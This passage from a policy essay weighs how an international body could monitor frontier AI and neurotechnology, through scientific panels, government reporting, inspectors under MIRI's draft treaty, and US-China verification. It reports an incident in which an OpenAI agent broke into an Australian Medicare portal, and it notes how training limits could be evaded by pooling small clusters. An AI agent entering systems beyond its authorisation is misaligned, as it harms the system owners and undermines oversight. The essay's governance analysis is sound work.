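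Export controls are also meant to serve the country that imposes them. The November rule, for example, restricts companies based on where they or their parents are headquartered, not on how dangerous the models they train are. An American company could rent 100,000 chips in Malaysia without needing the licence for remote access, while a supplier might refuse to rent 1,000 to a Chinese university hospital. A body that relied on these records would examine Chinese projects much more closely than American ones.

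The Entity List has the same bias. It is public and gives a monitor names to investigate, but each entry is one government's accusation, and BIS does not usually publish the intelligence behind it. A neutral body could use the facts in a licensing file, such as the number of chips and the delivery date, without accepting the US government's reasons for collecting them. But the US government may hesitate to share records that could reveal which Chinese buyers it is watching.

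## What kind of international body could do the monitoring

Governments and companies hold most of the records a monitor could use, and an international body would see only what they agreed to share. Its designers would therefore mainly have to decide how much access to ask for. A scientific panel would read public evidence, a reporting body would collect statements from governments, and an inspectorate would send staff into laboratories and data centres. In a reciprocal arrangement, two powers would check each other directly.

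| Design | Access needed | Proxies it could use | What it would miss | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Public sources only | Papers, evaluations, satellite images, trial registers | Whatever laboratories keep secret | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
| Reporting body | Written reports from governments | The same, plus totals for chips, large training runs, licences and implants | Whatever governments hide or do not know | UNESCO, for neurotechnology policy |
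| Inspectorate | Entry to sites, records and staff | Chip serial numbers, training logs, interviews | Undeclared sites, unless someone points to them | None in either field |
| Reciprocal arrangement | Whatever two states allow each other | Potentially all of these, plus each side's intelligence | Projects in other countries | The US-China AI dialogue, which so far involves no checking |

### What a panel can learn by reading

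The UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 experts, can start work without any laboratory's permission. The General Assembly asked it for one report a year summarizing existing research and excluded military AI from its mandate. The panel could compare satellite estimates of data centres with published evaluations and chip sales, and governments might trust the result more than a rival country's analysis.

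A yearly report is too slow to warn anyone about a particular training run, but it would work for keeping a compute threshold up to date. The panel could estimate how far the compute needed for a given capability had fallen since its last report, and a treaty's technical committee could adjust the threshold accordingly.

Neurotechnology has no equivalent panel. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in 2019. Under the last of its nine principles, governments and companies should anticipate and monitor unintended use and misuse. The OECD can compare its members' policies and publish guidance, but it has no inspectors, and China is not a member.

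### What governments would have to report

UNESCO has a much wider membership. In its Recommendation on neurotechnology, which took effect on 12 November 2025, it asks states to keep workplace use strictly voluntary and to rule out social control and unlawful surveillance of mental states. UNESCO also says states should set up oversight of neurotechnology in schools.

The reporting duties are much more limited. UNESCO's constitution requires members to report on what they have done about its recommendations, at times set by its General Conference. Such a report would describe laws and policies. Inside Privacy mentions a provision on strengthening existing systems for tracking adverse effects, but this concerns harm to patients. UNESCO has also promised tools to help states assess how ready they are to apply the Recommendation. UNESCO could therefore learn that a country had banned compulsory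 headsets at work without learning whether its army used them.

A short questionnaire would make these reports more useful. States could report how many people have experimental implants, who owns MEG scanners, and how many complaints there have been about compulsory use. Answers from a few countries would cover much of the field, since six countries account for 87% of the patent families that Hain and colleagues counted. But the United States, which accounts for 47%, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

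A government can also report only what it knows. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* notes that the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting. The main US agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. In China, several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that have no power to demand access to companies' models.

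The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. China could therefore answer some questions about training that the US government currently has no general power to ask.

### Eighty-four days

A 2026 incident in Australia is a good test of self-reporting. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

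OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 days to report it, depending on which day in August it found out. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If the rule had applied and the 72 hours had started when OpenAI found out, Australia would have heard 7 to 37 days sooner but would still have waited at least 47 days.

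A reporting deadline therefore shortens only part of the delay, probably the smaller part. To shorten the rest, developers would have to search their agents' logs sooner, or the owners of the affected systems would have to notice the intrusion themselves. An international body should accept reports from both developers and owners. If Australia reported an intrusion and the United States reported nothing, the body would know whom to ask, just as a chip register would reveal a sale that only the buyer had reported. Each report should also give the dates of the event, its discovery and the notification, so that the body could see whether discovery or notification took longer.

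OpenAI did eventually come forward, but a government that had built an agent to break into foreign systems would not, so the body could learn very little about secret projects from a lack of reports.

### A treaty with inspectors

MIRI has drafted an agreement that would need much more access (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until it can be done safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit dangerous research and the size of training runs, but people could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

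The draft would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require developers to declare those above $10^{22}$. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, so a single cluster small enough to go unregistered would be unlikely to exceed the limit.

However, someone could combine several small clusters. A 100-day run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes about 290 H100s. In a country with a million H100s, inspectors would have to account for 99.97% of them to rule out such a run, compared with 97% for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. No register of existing chips is likely to be that accurate for years. The draft would also cover many ordinary laboratories, including those at American universities that own 100 to 300 H100s. The protein-design model ESM3 took about as much compute as the upper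 limit, and the brain-recording model Brain-OF may have used enough that it would have to be declared.

The limits on research are meant to stop the training limit from becoming obsolete. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today will take $10^{24}$ in just over four years. The draft would therefore ban research that brings superintelligence closer, such as work on much more efficient training. It would also ban research that makes the agreement harder to verify, which might include better methods for training across distant sites.

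Inspectors could not check this ban by counting chips, because a researcher can test a new algorithm on a handful of them or work it out on paper. Scher and colleagues rely on legal prohibitions backed by several kinds of verification. Most of this verification would have to involve people, for example interviews with researchers, auditors working inside laboratories, whistleblowers and intelligence. If a country had 10,000 relevant researchers and inspectors could interview 500 a year, they would interview each researcher once every 20 years on average.

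The ban on research is the hardest part of the draft to verify, but it might still slow progress considerably. Most researchers would obey the law, and the rest would lose the conferences, published papers and large teams that help ideas spread. The ban would do much less to stop a small group working in secret for a government. It would also require the state to watch what scientists study, which many people would oppose even if they shared MIRI's fears about superintelligence.

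A less sweeping inspectorate might build on a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. As The Indian Express describes it, an outside evaluator would have the same access as an employee during a model's training and could test whether the model had crossed an agreed danger threshold. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

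Neither the United States nor China would readily give a foreign inspector that much access. Each could appoint its own evaluators, who would send an international body only agreed types of findings, such as whether a model had passed a particular test. Each country would then have to trust the other's evaluators, so the body might need the right to choose them from an approved list or repeat some of their tests.

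### Making a promise checkable

The most recent work on a reciprocal arrangement is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), from the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that also runs international dialogues on AI safety. The paper examines what the two countries could verify about each other and draws lessons from past cooperation. The team includes both Chinese and Western researchers, which is unusual in this field and makes the paper harder to dismiss as one side's plan.

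Monitoring begins with turning broad goals into claims that someone can check. A promise to keep AI under human control, for instance, is too vague to verify. A government could instead claim that a certain system cannot launch a cyberattack until a named officer has approved the attack with a digital signature. An inspector could then examine the software, try to bypass the approval step, and compare a sample of past operations with the signatures.

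The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight could mean an auditor reading a laboratory's safety records, proof could mean a cryptographic demonstration that a model passed an agreed test, and infrastructure could mean sealed meters in a data centre. The three could support each other, since an auditor can ask why a test was chosen and meter readings can help show whether the auditor saw all the large training runs.

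Shih and colleagues do not treat any of these mechanisms as ready for a treaty. The mechanisms differ in maturity, and the United States and China would need more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and companies to find arrangements both could accept. The paper therefore emphasizes research and development that both countries can trust. If American engineers designed a meter alone, for example, Chinese officials would reasonably wonder whether it also recorded other information.

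Such research could begin with a joint experiment like the one American and Soviet scientists ran in 1988, when they visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured the same explosions with their own instruments. Their governments disagreed about how accurately each could estimate the size of a test, and the experiment gave them shared data. Two years later a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons came into force with new verification rules.

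For AI, two countries could each bring their own meters to one data centre, where engineers would run training jobs of a known size. Each country's team would estimate the compute used and then see how far off it was. The engineers could use an open-weight model, so neither country would have to reveal a valuable one. In a further round, one team could disguise jobs for the other to find.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

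The US and China have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026 and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that Bessent did not explain how the system would work.

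Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents.

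Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these measures have no enforcement or verification mechanism. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and prevent accidental escalation. By that standard, the current measures could be worthwhile even without inspections.

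| Date in 2026 | What happened | Status by late November |
|---|---|---|
| September | Both governments announced an AI dialogue | Next round set for 27 November |
| September | Both agreed to create an incident channel | Not operating in mid-November |
| 10 November | Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing models before release | No published results |
| 19 November | Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control | In China's account of the meeting |
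| 20 November | Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in military AI decisions | In no written statement |

VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the incident channel was not yet working and that the two sides still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. United Daily News gave the date of the next round. The plan to compare testing methods, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), may be the most useful for later monitoring. For example, if both countries measured cyber capabilities in the same way, they could understand each other's results, though they would still have to decide whether to share them.

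The understanding on military AI is much less definite. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, by Bessent's account, the two leaders agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements issued after the talks included this agreement. Xi's own remark was about human control of AI in general, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which took it from China's state news agency.

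TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would have to define what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough. An officer who has five seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved, but perhaps not in the way either president intended.

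Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had already addressed this problem of definitions in September, in proposals that grew out of a long-running US-China dialogue on AI and national security. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed explicit red lines around nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

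These proposals would create rules and a way to talk, but would not give anyone the right to check compliance. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* notes that neither government has publicly endorsed them. The article also casts doubt on the hotline by noting that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on an existing line during the February 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon.

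IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a coordinating group supported by technical, industry and cybersecurity specialists, with a joint review after each incident. This would be closer to monitoring than a hotline, since a call might establish only that an attack was accidental. In a review, the country responsible would have to explain what its system had done, and the other could ask for logs to support the explanation.

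A working arrangement between the United States and China would cover most frontier AI, because they make the strongest models, but they could not inspect a laboratory in a third country without that country's consent. They might also overlook each other's violations when that suited both. In neurotechnology, the arrangement would leave out South Korea, whose applicants hold the second-largest number of patents in Hain and colleagues' study.

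### What people can reveal

Each of these designs would depend partly on people who know what a laboratory is doing, because they can reveal a project's purpose or an undeclared site. In August 2002, for example, an Iranian opposition group publicly identified a secret nuclear site at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited the following February and found a uranium enrichment plant.

Larger projects are harder to keep secret. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of disclosing a project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

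$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 100 people each have a 1% chance of revealing a project within a year, the project has a 63% chance of being revealed in that time. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. If a government picks 100 loyal people and reduces each one's chance to 0.1%, the project's chance falls to 10%. A monitor should therefore expect more help from human sources on a frontier training run, which may involve hundreds of people, than on a small decoding experiment in a military hospital.

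Interviews can reach people who would never come forward, but those people may be afraid to talk. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad. Many scientists still insisted on a witness or a tape recorder, presumably so they could prove to their government that they had revealed nothing.

An international body cannot protect people from the police of their own country, but it can make sources harder to identify. It could accept anonymous reports, store names separately from allegations, and inspect several sites when it suspects only one. Member states could promise not to punish anyone for contacting the body and offer residence to witnesses at risk. Fist and colleagues recommend that Congress pass whistleblower protections as part of a wider law on AI transparency. Such a law would help American employees,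 but an international body would need similar promises from every member.

Sources can also lie. An Iraqi defector known as "Curveball" told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States used the claim to argue for war in 2003, although its analysts had been given almost no chance to question him. No such laboratories existed, and he later admitted he had invented the story.

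The best protection against such mistakes is to ask for details that other proxies can confirm. Suppose an employee says that a building holds 5,000 undeclared H100s, which would draw about 6 megawatts. The body initially gives the claim a 30% chance of being true. It expects to find matching power use in 90% of true cases and 20% of false ones. If it finds a match, the probability rises to 66%, which would probably justify a visit but not a public accusation.

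National intelligence agencies can supply leads, as they did in North Korea. In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples showing that the country had produced plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite images then pointed to two sites that appeared to hold hidden nuclear waste. The IAEA asked to visit them, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the IAEA reported the country to the Security Council. The refusal was stronger evidence than Iraq's obstruction of inspectors a few years later, because the IAEA's samples already contradicted North Korea's declaration.

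Governments choose which intelligence to share with inspectors, and would usually send them after rivals. In Iraq in 2002 and 2003, inspectors visited many sites that intelligence agencies had recommended and found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. An international body could accept leads from any member and record how often each member's leads proved correct. It should also require some evidence from its own instruments or inspectors before accusing a state.

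### One body or two

If a single body monitored AI and neurotechnology, the same analysts could follow papers in both fields, because brain decoders are machine learning models. A small country would also have only one organisation to deal with.

AI and neurotechnology inspections would have little in common. AI inspectors would count chips and examine training logs, while neurotechnology inspectors would need to understand surgery, patient consent and hospital records. The rules would also differ, because a compute threshold would miss almost every brain decoder.

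There are also political reasons to monitor AI and neurotechnology through separate bodies. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier AI, but neurotechnology research is spread among more countries and companies. If one treaty covered both fields, a dispute over AI chips could delay a ban on compulsory brain monitoring that most governments might otherwise accept. States already divide nuclear and chemical inspections between the IAEA and the OPCW for similar reasons.

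Separate bodies for AI and neurotechnology, with a shared scientific panel, therefore look like the better choice. The panel could examine cases that involve both fields, such as a large AI model that learns to decode speech from many people's brain recordings. The AI body would eventually need inspectors, but the neurotechnology body could begin with reports, complaints and trial registers.

### Who would bear the cost

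Many governments would object that monitoring protects the countries already in the lead. They could point to the nuclear non-proliferation system, whose five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they volunteer, while other members must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. China already argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November, a Chinese spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA.

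Supporters of monitoring can reply that a duty to declare large training runs would fall mainly on the leaders, because few other countries have enough chips for one. A country without a large cluster would have nothing to declare and would learn more about the leaders' work. The body could also share its findings with all members and give each a vote on the budget and inspectors. This is a good answer for a system that only collects information.

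The reply is weaker if the agreement also limits training. Under MIRI's draft, companies that already had powerful models could presumably keep offering the safe ones, but a country without such a model could not train its own. Shared access to existing models might compensate, but a government that depended on a foreign company for access could lose it in a dispute. Any such treaty would have to guarantee access and specify what happens if a supplier withdraws it.

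In neurotechnology, the main objection is that monitoring would hamper medicine. Hospitals already deal with ethics committees and medical regulators, and another set of forms could delay trials for paralysed patients. Inspectors might also see medical records. Even national totals could identify patients, since fewer than 200 people worldwide have received a BCI implant and a small country might report only one.

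A monitor could avoid most of this by using records hospitals already produce, such as trial registrations, and by grouping small countries in its published totals. UNESCO's Recommendation also calls for governments to promote medical neurotechnology through tax incentives and grants, so its members have already accepted that oversight should not disadvantage patients.

The worst abuses are unlikely to take place in registered medical trials. An inspector looking for coercion would be more likely to find it in a prison, a barracks or a workplace where people had complained about neurotechnology headsets. Focusing inspections on these places would create little extra paperwork for hospitals, but the monitor would need access to institutions that governments guard much more closely.
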